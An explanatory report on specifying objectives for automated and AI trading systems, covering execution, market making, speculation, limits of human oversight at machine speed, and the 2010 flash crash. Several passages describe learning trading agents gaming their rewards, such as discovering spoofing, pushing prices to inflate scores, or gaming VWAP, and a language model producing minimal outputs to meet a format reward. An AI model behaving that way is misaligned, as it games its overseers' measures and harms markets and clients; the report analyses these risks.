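# Specifying objectives for autonomous trading systems that act faster than human oversight

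## How automated trading systems work and where people fit in

Automated trading systems are computer programs that buy and sell financial assets such as shares, bonds and currencies without a person deciding on each order. Banks, fund managers and specialist trading firms run them. Developers give each program a goal, which may be a formula to maximise, a target with limits around it or, more recently, an instruction in ordinary words. The program then chooses when to trade, how much and at what price. Colleagues can question a human trader who starts behaving oddly, but a program with an error in its goal can do damage by sending thousands of orders before anyone watching notices.

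### The order book and price impact

Most stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price. A small one for a single share might look like this:

| Side | Price | Shares on offer or wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $100.03 | 500 |
| Sell | $100.02 | 400 |
| Sell | $100.01 | 200 |
| Buy | $99.99 | 300 |
| Buy | $99.98 | 500 |
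| Buy | $99.97 | 600 |

The best buying price (the bid) is $99.99 and the best selling price (the ask) is $100.01. The two-cent difference is the spread, and the halfway point, $100.00, is the mid-price, which traders often treat as the current price. A trader can add an order to the list and wait, or trade at once against the orders already there. A trader who wants 500 shares right away buys all 200 at $100.01 and then 300 of the 400 at $100.02, and pays $50,008, an average of $100.016 a share. The lowest remaining ask is now $100.02, so the mid-price has risen by half a cent.

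Price impact is the change in price that a trader's own orders cause. It is temporary if it fades. For example, new sellers may refill the $100.01 level within seconds, returning the mid-price to $100.00. But other traders don't know why someone wanted 500 shares in a hurry, and a few will suspect good news about the company. If they raise their quotes and the book settles at $100.00 bid and $100.02 ask, the mid-price stays a cent higher, and that cent is permanent impact. Firms can't observe the two parts separately, because the price also moves for other reasons, so they estimate them from past trades.

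### What the programs try to do

An execution algorithm carries out a decision that someone else has made. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 100,000 shares, but the book above has buyers for only 1,400. The algorithm splits the order into small pieces and trades them over hours. A common type is designed to match the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which is the average price of the day's trades, weighted by size. It sells more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet. Selling quickly pushes the price down more, but selling slowly leaves the fund exposed to price changes in the meantime.

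A market maker continuously offers to buy and sell an asset, and earns the difference between its two prices, called the spread. If it buys at $99.99 and sells at $100.01, it earns two cents on each share. The risk comes from its inventory, the quantity of the asset it holds. If it buys 1,000 shares at $99.99 and can resell them only at $99.90, it loses $90, as much as it earns from the spread on 4,500 shares. Market makers that hold too much therefore lower both prices to attract buyers and discourage sellers.

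A speculative trader takes a position because they expect the price to move, but the spread and the impact mean the position starts at a loss. A trader who bought the 500 shares for $50,008 and immediately sold them to the waiting buyers would receive $49,993, a loss of $15. The bids have to rise by more than three cents before the trade makes a profit.

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that writes standards for wholesale markets, reviewed current practice in *AI in Trading* (2026), based on discussions with its members. The review found that artificial intelligence is most often used in small modules of larger trading systems. For instance, a model might forecast prices and volumes for a VWAP algorithm while conventional code still splits and schedules the order.

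Some components learn what to do. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to make the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. A learning execution algorithm might use the time left, the shares left and the state of the order book to choose how many shares to sell in the next ten seconds. Its reward is the money received compared with some benchmark. Over many thousands of practice runs, training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Because the goal of training is a high total reward over a whole run, the policy may accept a poor price now for better ones later. Developers write the reward function, the formula that scores the results, rather than the policy itself. Anything the formula omits doesn't affect what the system learns unless a separate limit accounts for it.

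### The goal the firm wants and the goal the system gets

The stated objective is the goal given to the system, while the intended objective is what the firm wants from the system, including lawful conduct and acceptable effects on the market. For the pension fund's sale, the stated objective might be to sell 100,000 shares by the close at an average price as far above VWAP as possible. The fund would also like the program to avoid badly distorting the price for others, avoid misleading anyone, and stop selling if the market is collapsing. An experienced human trader would assume most of this without being told, but the program has only the formula it was given.

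In an example from FMSB, a system rewarded for good execution might, in principle, learn to place large orders on the opposite side of the book and cancel them quickly, because this changes the chance that its real orders find a counterparty. This would improve the system's score, but a regulator would recognise it as spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand.

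Such gaps are hard to find and correct by watching the score for oddities, because the system's own trades move the prices used to calculate it. Suppose the reward for a speculative program values its holdings at the last traded price, which seems reasonable. The program buys the 500 shares from the example. The last trade was at $100.02, so the holding is valued at $50,010 and the program records a $2 profit, although selling the shares immediately would lose $15. The program's own buying produced the recorded profit, and another purchase would raise the last price and the score further.

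Valuing the shares at the mid-price turns the $2 gain into a loss of $5.50, which is closer to the truth. But if the program already owned 10,000 shares, the half-cent rise in the mid-price adds $50 to their recorded value, so buying another 500 shares at a bad price again looks profitable. A learning system can learn to exploit this without understanding it, by trying the action and receiving the reward. FMSB describes a related failure in which a learning agent treats short-term price movements caused by its own orders as signals, trades faster in response, and pushes the price further.

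Other traders also react. When a market maker's rivals see it lowering its quotes, they may lower theirs, and the market no longer matches the conditions in which it learned or tested its behaviour. In another of FMSB's hypothetical cases, two large dealers separately install learning agents to make markets in corporate bonds. Because the agents resemble each other and respond to the same events, both may withdraw their offers at the same time, and the price moves sharply. Each dealer could examine its own system and find no mistake. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system as a whole, made a similar point in November 2026. It thinks AI agents could speed up movements of money and leave less time to respond even when each one works according to its intended objective, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial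 AI* (2026). "Intended" has a narrower sense here than above, since a firm whose aims included its effects on the market would not be satisfied with that result. Such a firm would still have trouble measuring its share of those effects.

Market conditions also change for outside reasons. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) notes that where economic relationships can shift quickly, it is hard to anticipate what AI systems will do, and to test and set limits on the more autonomous ones. A formula that matched the firm's wishes in calm trading may therefore stop matching them in a crisis, even if nobody has changed it.

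### How fast machines and people act

Exchanges and the fastest trading programs work in millionths of a second. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) used message records from the London Stock Exchange to study races, in which several firms each try to act first on the same news. Races took place about once a minute in each of the largest UK shares and most often lasted between 5 and 10 microseconds. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma, Yund and colleagues, 2015) measured how quickly 1,469 people pressed a button when they saw a signal. After correction for equipment delays, the average was 213 milliseconds, more than 20,000 times as long as a 10-microsecond race.

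Supervising a trading system takes longer than pressing a button when a light flashes, because the supervisor has to learn that something is wrong, work out whether it is a fault or just a wild market, and decide whether to stop a system that may be making money. The European Union's technical standard on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, allows up to five seconds for a real-time alert to appear after the event that triggers it. The supervisor's diagnosis and decision can take far longer. In August 2012 faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm. That is roughly 1,500 orders a second, or about 300 in the time a person needs to press a button and over 7,000 in the five seconds an alert may take.

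Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are slow by these standards. As a rough guide, a short answer may take a fraction of a second and a long chain of reasoning several minutes, depending on the model and the hardware. Because of this delay, the language models in FMSB's example of a currency dealer are several steps away from the market. They turn news and analysts' reports into a signal, and faster programs set the prices.

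| Event | Typical or reported time |
|---|---|
| Race between trading programs | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Person's reaction to a simple signal | About 0.2 seconds |
| Language model's response | A fraction of a second to minutes |
| Alert to a supervisor under RTS 6 | Up to 5 seconds |
| Knight Capital's faulty orders, start to stop | About 45 minutes |

These speeds largely determine what a person can do. In one arrangement, often called a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. This works well for the pension fund's decision to sell, which is made once and can wait overnight, but it cannot work for the orders that follow. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each of Knight's 4 million orders would have needed more than 460 days, working without breaks. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, accepted in the speech *Agents of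 change* that relying on a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic".

In the other arrangement, a human on the loop, a person watches the system and can stop it. FMSB describes current supervision of trading systems this way. Automatic checks outside the AI component test price, order size and total position before orders reach the market, and a trader can intervene. FMSB also wants every AI agent that makes markets to have an identifiable owner of its code and an identifiable person accountable for its use. By the time a screen shows a bad pattern, the orders that made it have already traded. The person watching can only prevent later orders, so the automatic limits are the only protection in the first seconds.

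Firms can mix the two arrangements by size or risk. *ICMA 2026* (2026), a report from a bond-market conference, says that Aberdeen Investments adopted "no-touch" trading in 2023, mainly for index-tracking funds and low-value trades. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, similarly supports selective human involvement in its final guidance on AI. A brief Chinese notice, 中财网's *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026), reports that the board wants firms to set clear triggers at which an AI system must obtain human approval, and that it warns such systems may interpret preset goals in unexpected ways. These triggers suit decisions that can wait, but a market maker's quote may already be wrong after a second.

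### How autonomous trading systems are in late 2026

Many firms already rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions, as FMSB notes, and have done so for years without anyone approving individual orders. Autonomous AI systems, which choose their own investments or strategy and trade on them with little supervision, remain rare. FMSB found no fully autonomous systems in wholesale trading in February 2026, and understood that firms were not using generative AI directly to trade.

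A later Bank of England report, published in July, similarly found that trading firms were using the more autonomous AI systems primarily for research, coding help, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. Breeden had said the same at a conference a week earlier, but she cited FMSB's review, so her speech and the review should not count as separate findings. The review also relies on the accounts of practitioners, whose firms would rather avoid new rules, and it concludes that there is no clear need for AI-specific rules.

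Better evidence comes from a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in UK markets, published in October, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Business Quarter gives the figures for AI agents, which are systems that carry out sequences of actions towards a goal:

| Use of AI agents | Share of full-survey respondents |
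|---|---|
| Support for decisions that people control | 80% |
| Actions within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | 2% |

These cover all kinds of financial firms and tasks, so the 22% is weak evidence about trading desks. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reports the survey's finding that autonomous use in trading "remains limited". Fewer than one firm in ten expected to have agents executing trades within a year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. The same summary lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades. Only about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, so the 2% with broad autonomy amounts to perhaps two companies, and all the answers were self-reported.

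Traders broadly agree with the regulators. They told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while, though they have a personal stake in the question. Some of their managers have begun to see it differently. One, in *AI could shrink trader roles*, wondered about replacing ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager, which would leave one person watching eight systems.

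Cryptocurrency markets may get there sooner. Bots already trade on crypto exchanges, and in *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026), the head of the analytics firm Nansen said that trading through agents would be the norm by 2028. He was forecasting his own industry, though, and letting an agent trade some of a customer's money is very different from letting one manage a bank's balance sheet. The Bank's July report suggests a less dramatic route for the big regulated firms, which may come to rely on AI systems directly for trading and portfolio decisions if those systems start to beat older models in tests.

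## Writing the objective for execution, market making and speculation

Execution algorithms, market makers and speculative programs each have a standard formula that researchers still build on. Each formula balances money against risk, but the measure of risk differs. For execution it is the uncertainty in the cost of a sale, for market making it is the inventory held, and for speculation it is usually how much returns vary.

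### Execution: expected cost and uncertainty

The usual starting point is the objective that Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, proposed. A program has to sell a block of shares over several periods, and it looks for the schedule that makes this number as small as possible:

U = E + λV

E is the expected cost, which is the value of the shares at the starting price minus the money the program expects to receive. V is the variance of the cost, which measures how far the actual cost may stray from the average. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in dollars. λ (lambda) is the firm's risk aversion, which is how many dollars of expected cost it would accept to reduce the variance by one squared dollar.

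In the simplest version, both parts follow from the schedule:

E = a × (n₁² + n₂² + … )

V = σ² × (x₁² + x₂² + … )

Here n is the number of shares sold in each period and x is the number left afterwards. The temporary impact, a, is the fall in price for each share sold in a period, and σ is the volatility, the typical size of a random price change over one period. The full formula adds half the spread, fees and permanent impact, but if permanent impact is proportional to the amount sold, these terms add up to nearly the same total for any schedule.

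Suppose a fund has to sell 100,000 shares within five periods. Every 10,000 shares sold in a period lower the price received by 1 cent, and volatility is 20 cents a period. Selling everything at once lowers the price by 10 cents a share, which costs $10,000. The standard deviation of this cost is zero, because the model assumes the sale finishes before the price moves for other reasons.

Selling 20,000 shares in each period costs only 2 cents a share, or $2,000 in total. But the fund still holds 80,000 shares after the first period, then 60,000, 40,000 and 20,000. The squares of these numbers add up to 12 billion, and multiplying by 0.20² gives a variance of 480 million squared dollars. The standard deviation is about $21,900, so random price moves affect the result far more than the $2,000 cost does.

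The risk aversion decides between the two. Equal slices score 2,000 + 480,000,000λ, and selling at once scores 10,000. The scores are equal when λ is about 0.0000167. Below that, equal slices win, and above it, selling at once wins. Usually neither is the best choice, because the program can also sell more at the start and less later. Almgren and Chriss derived the best schedule for any λ, and for this sale it gives:

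| Risk aversion λ (per dollar) | Shares sold in first period | Expected cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal slices) | 20,000 | $2,000 | $21,909 |
| 0.000001 | 24,416 | $2,035 | $20,166 |
| 0.00001 | 46,596 | $3,107 | $12,462 |
| 0.0001 | 82,843 | $7,071 | $3,483 |
| No limit (sell at once) | 100,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

Moving from the first row to the second costs $35 and lowers the standard deviation by more than $1,700. In this model, a small extra cost generally reduces risk a lot when the schedule is close to equal slices, so Almgren and Chriss concluded that it never makes sense in theory to ignore risk completely. A firm can't work out from market data which row to choose, though. Few people have a feeling for a number like 0.00001, so it is probably better to show the person responsible a table like this and ask which result they would accept.

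A fixed λ also makes the program sell the same percentage of an order in each period whatever the order's size, though most traders would sell a large order more slowly. If the fund had a million shares to sell instead of 100,000, both parts of the formula would grow a hundredfold, so the best schedule would not change. Almgren and Chriss also considered minimising value at risk, the cost that the sale will stay below with a chosen probability. At 95%, this is E plus 1.645 standard deviations. For 100,000 shares it is $10,000 for selling at once and about $38,000 for equal slices. For a million shares it is $1 million and about $560,000, so equal slices become the better choice. However, a program that minimises value at risk and recalculates halfway through will abandon its original plan even if nothing unexpected has happened, whereas the plan that minimises E + λV stays the best one throughout.

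The formula assumes that volatility and impact stay constant. Almgren and Chriss warned that an unexpected event can make any schedule wrong, and they advised traders to watch the market and react quickly, or to enter a higher volatility than they expect. People react too slowly for the first suggestion to help much with fast programs. The formula also counts a falling price as a cost only on the fund's own shares. If the fund's selling frightens others into selling too, the formula doesn't count their losses.

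### Benchmarks for judging an execution

E measures cost from the arrival price, the price when the order starts. The economist André Perold called this cost implementation shortfall in 1988. It compares the portfolio a manager decided on with the one the trades produced (Mittal, *Implementation Shortfall*). The program's own trades can't change a price set before they began. For this reason, Madhavan (2002) thought criticisms about gaming apply to some extent to every benchmark except those fixed before trading.

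Trading costs measured against the arrival price are noisy. If the average cost is $2,000 and the standard deviation is $21,900, a firm would need about 1,900 similar orders to estimate the average with a standard error of $500. VWAP removes much of this noise because it rises and falls with the day's prices. VWAP orders made up around half of all institutional trading, according to a 2006 survey cited in *Equilibrium Effects of Intraday Order-Splitting Benchmarks* (2018).

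But a program's own trades can move VWAP. Suppose that selling the fund's 100,000 shares permanently lowers the price from $100 to $99.50, and that other traders exchange 900,000 shares evenly over the day. If the program also sells evenly, it receives about $99.75 a share on average. If it sells everything in the first tenth of the day, it receives perhaps 5 cents a share less because of temporary impact, but most other trading then happens at $99.50, which lowers VWAP.

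| Schedule | Average price received | VWAP | Result against VWAP | Shortfall from arrival price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even selling | $99.75 | $99.75 | 0 cents | $25,000 |
| Fast selling | $99.70 | $99.54 | +16 cents | $30,000 |

The pension fund in the previous section asked for a price as far above VWAP as possible. That objective favours the schedule that earns the fund $5,000 less. *Bayesian Trading Cost Analysis and Ranking of Broker Algorithms* (2019) describes this form of gaming and notes that faster traders can easily exploit a predictable VWAP schedule. The incentive is stronger when a broker guarantees VWAP to the client and keeps any difference, since fast selling would earn the broker about $16,000 in this example. *VWAP execution and guaranteed VWAP* (2013) calls this VWAP manipulation but not market price manipulation, arguing that the order has the same overall impact either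 way.

VWAP also stops being informative when an order is large. If the program accounts for 80% of the day's volume and sells at $99.50 while others trade at $99.60, VWAP is $99.52. Measured against VWAP, the program appears to have lost 2 cents a share, although it sold at 50 cents below the starting price. Madhavan pointed out that traders then have little reason to control costs.

Other benchmarks have similar problems. A broker paid at the closing price can profit by pushing that price with its own trades, according to *Volume Weighted Average Price Optimal Execution* (2015). Contracts that pay the time-weighted average price (TWAP), a plain average over the period, are "structurally exposed to manipulation" in the model of *Pricing and Hedging Financial Derivatives in Merger&Acquisition Deals with Price Impact* (2026). Even honest use of a benchmark may have side effects. *Equilibrium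 Effects* modelled investors penalised for straying from a TWAP schedule, and predicted more volatile prices and lower liquidity on days with stronger penalties. A fixed percentage of market volume, another common target, sets neither a price nor a deadline, and this mattered in the flash crash of May 2010.

Arrival price can also mislead if the score covers only completed trades. Suppose the arrival price is $100, and the program sells 60,000 of 100,000 shares at $100.05 before the price falls to $99. The completed trades show a gain of $3,000, but the whole order is $37,000 behind. A firm can avoid this by counting unsold shares and by not letting the program choose the order's official arrival time. *Bayesian Trading Cost Analysis* recommends using shortfall and VWAP together with reversion, which is how far the price bounces back after trading ends. A good result against VWAP with a large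 shortfall and a large bounce is a sign that the program has been pushing the price.

### Market making: quotes that depend on inventory

A market maker doesn't have an order to finish, so its formula has to say which prices to offer. The standard model comes from Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*. Their market maker maximises the expected value of −exp(−γW), where W is its final wealth, made up of cash and inventory valued at the mid-price, and γ (gamma) is its risk aversion. The shape of this function makes a loss hurt more than an equal gain helps. An approximate solution gives two simple rules:

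Reservation price = s − qγσ²(T − t)

Spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) × ln(1 + γ/k)

The reservation price is what a share is worth to the market maker given what it already holds. It starts at the mid-price s and falls as the inventory q grows, by an amount that depends on risk aversion, volatility and the time left in the session, T − t. The market maker sets its two quotes at equal distances from this price. The first part of the spread compensates the market maker for risk. The second reflects the trade-off between earning more on each trade and trading less often, where k measures how quickly trades become less frequent as a quote moves away from the mid-price.

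The model's simulations used s = $100, σ = 2, γ = 0.1, k = 1.5 and a session of length 1. If the market maker holds 3 shares halfway through, its reservation price is 100 − 3 × 0.1 × 4 × 0.5, or $99.40. The spread is $0.20 + $1.29 = $1.49, so it bids $98.65 and asks $100.15. Because the ask is much closer to the mid-price than the bid is, the next trade is about six times as likely to be a sale as a purchase.

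At this point in the session, each extra share lowers both quotes by 20 cents. With 4 shares the ask is slightly below the mid-price, and with 10 it is more than a dollar below. The basic formula has no maximum inventory, so the firm has to set one.

Avellaneda and Stoikov ran 1,000 simulated sessions at each of several levels of risk aversion. They compared their rule with a market maker that used the same average spread but always centred it on the mid-price:

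| Risk aversion γ | Profit, inventory rule | Standard deviation | Profit, centred quotes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68.6 | 8.7 | 68.8 | 12.8 |
| 0.1 | 65.0 | 6.6 | 68.4 | 12.7 |
| 1 | 31.4 | 5.0 | 44.0 | 11.0 |

At γ = 0.1, the inventory rule reduces profit by 5% and its standard deviation by roughly half. At γ = 1, it reduces profit by 29%, which is a poor trade-off for most firms.

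The formula values any shares left at the end of the session at the mid-price, as if the market maker could sell them without paying the spread. With 1% of the session left, holding 3 shares lowers the quotes by only about a cent, so the program does little to sell them just when a real firm might want to end the day with none. The model also leaves out traders who know more than the market maker, and it assumes that the market maker's quotes don't affect the mid-price. *Performative Market Making* (2025) disputes the last assumption, arguing that the inventory rule can move the price and so create a risk for the market maker using it.

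Designers usually give a learning market maker a penalty for holding inventory instead of a formula for setting quotes. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) uses a reward that adds the cash from each step's trades to the change in the inventory's value at the mid-price, then subtracts a small penalty for each unit held. Over a whole run, the changes in inventory value cancel out, except for the value of what remains at the end. So if the program has to close its position with real trades, the price-pushing described earlier adds nothing to the total reward simply by raising the mid-price along the way. Including the changes in value only gives the program earlier feedback, a technique called potential-based reward shaping.

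In a simulated market of random traders, with a small limit on order size, the penalty lowered average profit from 7.95 to 6.03 and its standard deviation from 8.20 to 2.81. When the market also included traders who reacted to the order book, the standard deviation fell only from 3.05 to 2.20. Cheridito and Weiss took the smaller effect as a sign that a fixed penalty works poorly when trading depends on market conditions, and suggested an adaptive penalty. But the second market also had much less risk to remove, so it is still unclear whether an adaptive penalty would work better.

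In another test, letting the program end the session with some inventory, valued at the mid-price, raised its average profit in the market of random traders from 7.95 to 8.36. The program avoided the cost of closing its position, but a firm that had to sell those shares the next morning would still pay that cost.

A less obvious risk of omitting an inventory term from the reward is that the program may earn nothing. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026) compared two programs rewarded for realised profit, one of which was also penalised for high inventory and low cash. The program without the penalty repeatedly earned exactly zero, perhaps because it had learned that most trades lost money. Realised profit also excludes the loss on a position until the program sells it.

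### Speculation: return and the risks that stay hidden

The simplest objective for a speculative program is profit. Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, calculated it for each period as the position held multiplied by the price change, minus a charge for changing the position. This counts trading costs but ignores risk, so a steady gain and a wild gamble with the same average score equally. *Trade-R1* (2026), a study of language models that reason about trades, warns that training on realised profit alone can teach a model to exploit volatility. And where the program's own orders move the price, a profit reward can lead it to manipulation, as Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) found in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*

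Most fund managers prefer the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above a safe interest rate by the standard deviation of returns. Traders convert a daily ratio to a yearly one by multiplying it by the square root of about 252, the number of trading days in a year. A yearly ratio of 1 is respectable.

A learning program needs a reward after each step, but the Sharpe ratio describes a whole record. Moody and Saffell therefore used the differential Sharpe ratio, which measures how much the latest return changes the ratio:

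D = (B × ΔA − ½ × A × ΔB) / (B − A²)^(3/2)

A is a running average of past returns and B is a running average of their squares. ΔA is the latest return minus A, and ΔB is the latest squared return minus B. In a simulation covering 1970 to 1994, a program trained on this reward switched between US shares and Treasury bills. It reached a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.34 for holding the shares.

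The formula can penalize large gains. Suppose a very smooth strategy averages 0.1% a day with a standard deviation of 0.2%, so that A is 0.1 and B is 0.05 in percentage terms. A gain of 0.5% gives the highest possible reward, about 1.25. A gain of 1% gives a reward of −0.31, because it increases the measured variability more than it helps the average. *The Recurrent Reinforcement Learning Crypto Agent* (2022) notes that punishing unusually large gains contradicts what most investors mean by risk. One remedy is to count only bad returns as risk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) tested such a reward, based on downside deviation, alongside the differential Sharpe ratio and plain returns.

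A rare, large loss is a more serious problem. Suppose a strategy earns $1,000 almost every day but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of losing $2 million. Selling insurance against market crashes can look like this. On average the strategy loses about $1,000 a day, but the chance of getting through 250 trading days without the loss is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%. The record then shows a profit of $250,000, and the Sharpe ratio has no upper limit because the returns don't vary. A firm would need nearly 3,000 trading days, about 12 years, for a 95% chance of seeing the loss once or more.

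Other risk measures don't reliably reveal the danger. Drawdown, the fall from the highest value reached so far, is zero throughout the quiet year. Value at risk at the 99% level shows a $1,000 gain even if the firm knows the true odds, because the loss happens on fewer than 1% of days. Conditional value at risk, the average result over the worst 1% of days, shows a loss of about $199,000 with the true odds, but a $1,000 gain when calculated from the quiet year's data. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Execution via a Conditional Value-at-Risk Objective* (2022) uses this measure in place of variance for execution.

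Changing the formula alone can't solve this, because the event is missing from the data. The firm has to add losses it thinks are possible, for example by including invented crashes in training, and guess how often they occur. It should also treat a very high Sharpe ratio with no bad days as a reason to check whether the strategy earns its returns by taking a risk that hasn't yet produced a loss.

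### Recent work on rewards for learning systems

Much recent research combines several measures to address the weaknesses of using just one. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025) use a weighted sum of annual return, downside risk, return relative to a benchmark, and the Treynor ratio, which compares return with exposure to the overall market. The firm can change the weights. They argue that a single measure invites reward hacking, where a program raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. That is plausible, but the firm must then choose four numbers instead of one, and in the quiet year described above, both the return and the downside risk would have looked excellent.

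Counting costs properly may matter at least as much. Researchers often charge a learning program 0.1% per trade, regardless of size, but empirical studies suggest that a large order's effect on the price grows roughly with the square root of its share of daily volume. With daily volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume might move the price by 0.2%, and one for 4% by 0.4%. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, trained programs on Nasdaq shares with a flat charge and then with costs that grew with order size. Their reward was the differential Sharpe ratio minus a penalty for new drawdowns. In the most extreme case, the change cut average daily trading costs from $200,000 to $8,000, while the total return fell only from 22% to 18%. The effect on returns varied a lot between learning methods, and some did better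 under the new costs, so the evidence is stronger for the fall in trading.

A correct reward doesn't guarantee a good trading program. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, used a game whose best strategy is known mathematically, in which a broker takes orders from clients and trades in the market to control the resulting inventory. They checked that the reward matched the broker's true payoff, then trained programs with a common reinforcement learning method. The simpler type of program came close to the best strategy when one group of clients sent no orders, but when those clients traded at random, it averaged −7.06 while the best strategy earned 0.13.

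The program could imitate the best strategy fairly well when the researchers showed it the right actions, so it was capable of better. A more likely cause was the component that estimates future rewards, which picked the better of two similar actions only 52% of the time. Adding a shaping term based on the known solution did not reliably improve the results. Multiplying every reward by 100, which is like switching from dollars to cents and doesn't change the best strategy, made the results worse in all five training runs. A firm that observes bad behaviour therefore shouldn't assume that the objective is at fault. Trying the same training on a problem with a known answer can help show whether the fault lies in the objective or the training.

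These problems also arise with language models. *Trading-R1* (2025) trained a model to write investment analyses, at first with a single score that combined rewards for well-structured text and for market results. The model learned to produce "minimum viable outputs", which met the format but contained little analysis. The paper then switched to training structure first and adding market results later. *GIFT* (2026) uses a language model to propose extra reward terms for a conventional trading program, but does not let the model trade. It evaluates the terms before use, which at least gives people time to read the proposed objective.

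### What the specification should record

The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) asks researchers who claim that a system improves with experience to report which signals it optimises, over what horizon, and with what safeguards against reward hacking. A firm needs somewhat more than that to judge an objective. For the sale of 100,000 shares, a short record might look like this:

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
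| Horizon | Five periods, then stop and report any unsold shares |
| Risk aversion | 0.00001 per dollar; expected cost $3,107, standard deviation $12,462 |
| Costs counted | Half the spread, fees, and 1 cent of impact per 10,000 shares sold in a period |
| Open positions | Value unsold shares at what the current buy orders would pay |
| Data failure | If no valid price arrives for two seconds, cancel open orders, send no more and alert the trader |

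The effect of a longer deadline depends on how risk-averse the program is. At this risk aversion, the program would sell about 63% of its shares in the first 1.6 periods even without a deadline, so a longer deadline would change little. At a risk aversion of 0.000001, selling the same fraction takes five periods, and a longer deadline would slow the program noticeably. For a speculative program, the horizon should also specify how many years of data the objective covers, since a single year will often not include a rare loss.

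The risk-aversion parameter needs a unit. The table's value is 0.00001 per dollar, which becomes 0.0000001 when prices are in cents. If someone converts all prices to cents but leaves the parameter at 0.00001, the program sells about 97,600 shares in the first period instead of 46,600, and the expected cost triples to about $9,500. Recording the expected cost and standard deviation next to the parameter makes such a mistake easy to notice.

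The entry for costs should list both the costs included and those left out. Borrowing fees, for example, matter for a program that bets on falling prices, and Abbade and Costa list them among the costs their tests omitted. Penalties for breaking market rules also belong in this entry if the firm uses them. The record should also give the price used to value open positions and identify who must close them. A market maker allowed to value its end-of-day inventory at the mid-price will report a higher profit than one that must sell it, even if both trade equally well.

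Data failures need a separate instruction because the system calculates its objective from the same data. Suppose the price feed of the market maker above freezes at $100 while the real price drops to $97. It still bids $98.65, so other traders sell to it. Each purchase lowers its bid by 20 cents, so it would buy nine shares before the bid fell below the real price. It would calculate that it had bought all nine below the market price, because it would still be using $100.

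The right response depends on the system. A market maker should normally cancel its quotes, but it will still hold its inventory. An execution algorithm that pauses leaves the fund exposed to the market, and one that continues may sell at a terrible price. A speculative program might do best to keep a small position and close a large one, but it can't estimate the cost of closing without a working price. The firm has to make these choices in advance, and should also say who may restart the system and what they must check first.

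## A selling target that ignored price: the flash crash of May 2010

A fixed share of market volume is one of the simplest targets for an execution algorithm. The program measures how much the market trades and sells a set percentage of that amount, so it needs no forecast of prices or volatility. On 6 May 2010 a US fund manager used such a target for a very large order. While the program was selling, US share prices plunged and began to recover, in what traders call the flash crash. Most of the fall had reversed within about half an hour.

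The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, investigated the crash together. The joint findings their staff published on 30 September 2010 appear in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main passages and adds their own study of the trades in the futures market.

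### The order

The joint findings don't name the fund manager, but the press soon identified it as Waddell & Reed. It held a large share portfolio and wanted protection against falling prices, so it sold E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The seller gains when the index falls, which offsets losses on the shares. The order was for 75,000 contracts, each worth about $55,000 that day, for a total of about $4.1 billion.

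The program started at 2:32 p.m. New York time. It was instructed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". If the market had traded 10,000 contracts in that minute, the program would try to sell 900. The percentage was not unusual. Lehalle (2013), in *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process*, noted that programs of this type were often instructed to follow 20% of volume.

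By Kirilenko and colleagues' figures, the market traded an average of about 5,900 contracts a minute over the three days before the crash. At that rate the program would have sold about 530 a minute and finished in 2 hours and 20 minutes, but it finished in about 20 minutes. According to the joint findings, the same manager had made a sale of at least this size before, by combining manual trading with algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours.

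### Volume and willing buyers

The target is based on the assumption that high volume means many willing buyers. This is roughly true in ordinary trading, where selling 900 contracts usually moves the price less in a busy market than in a quiet one. But volume measures how often contracts change hands, and is a poor measure of how many people want to keep them. If one contract passes through ten traders in a minute, the volume is ten, even if none of them wants to own it.

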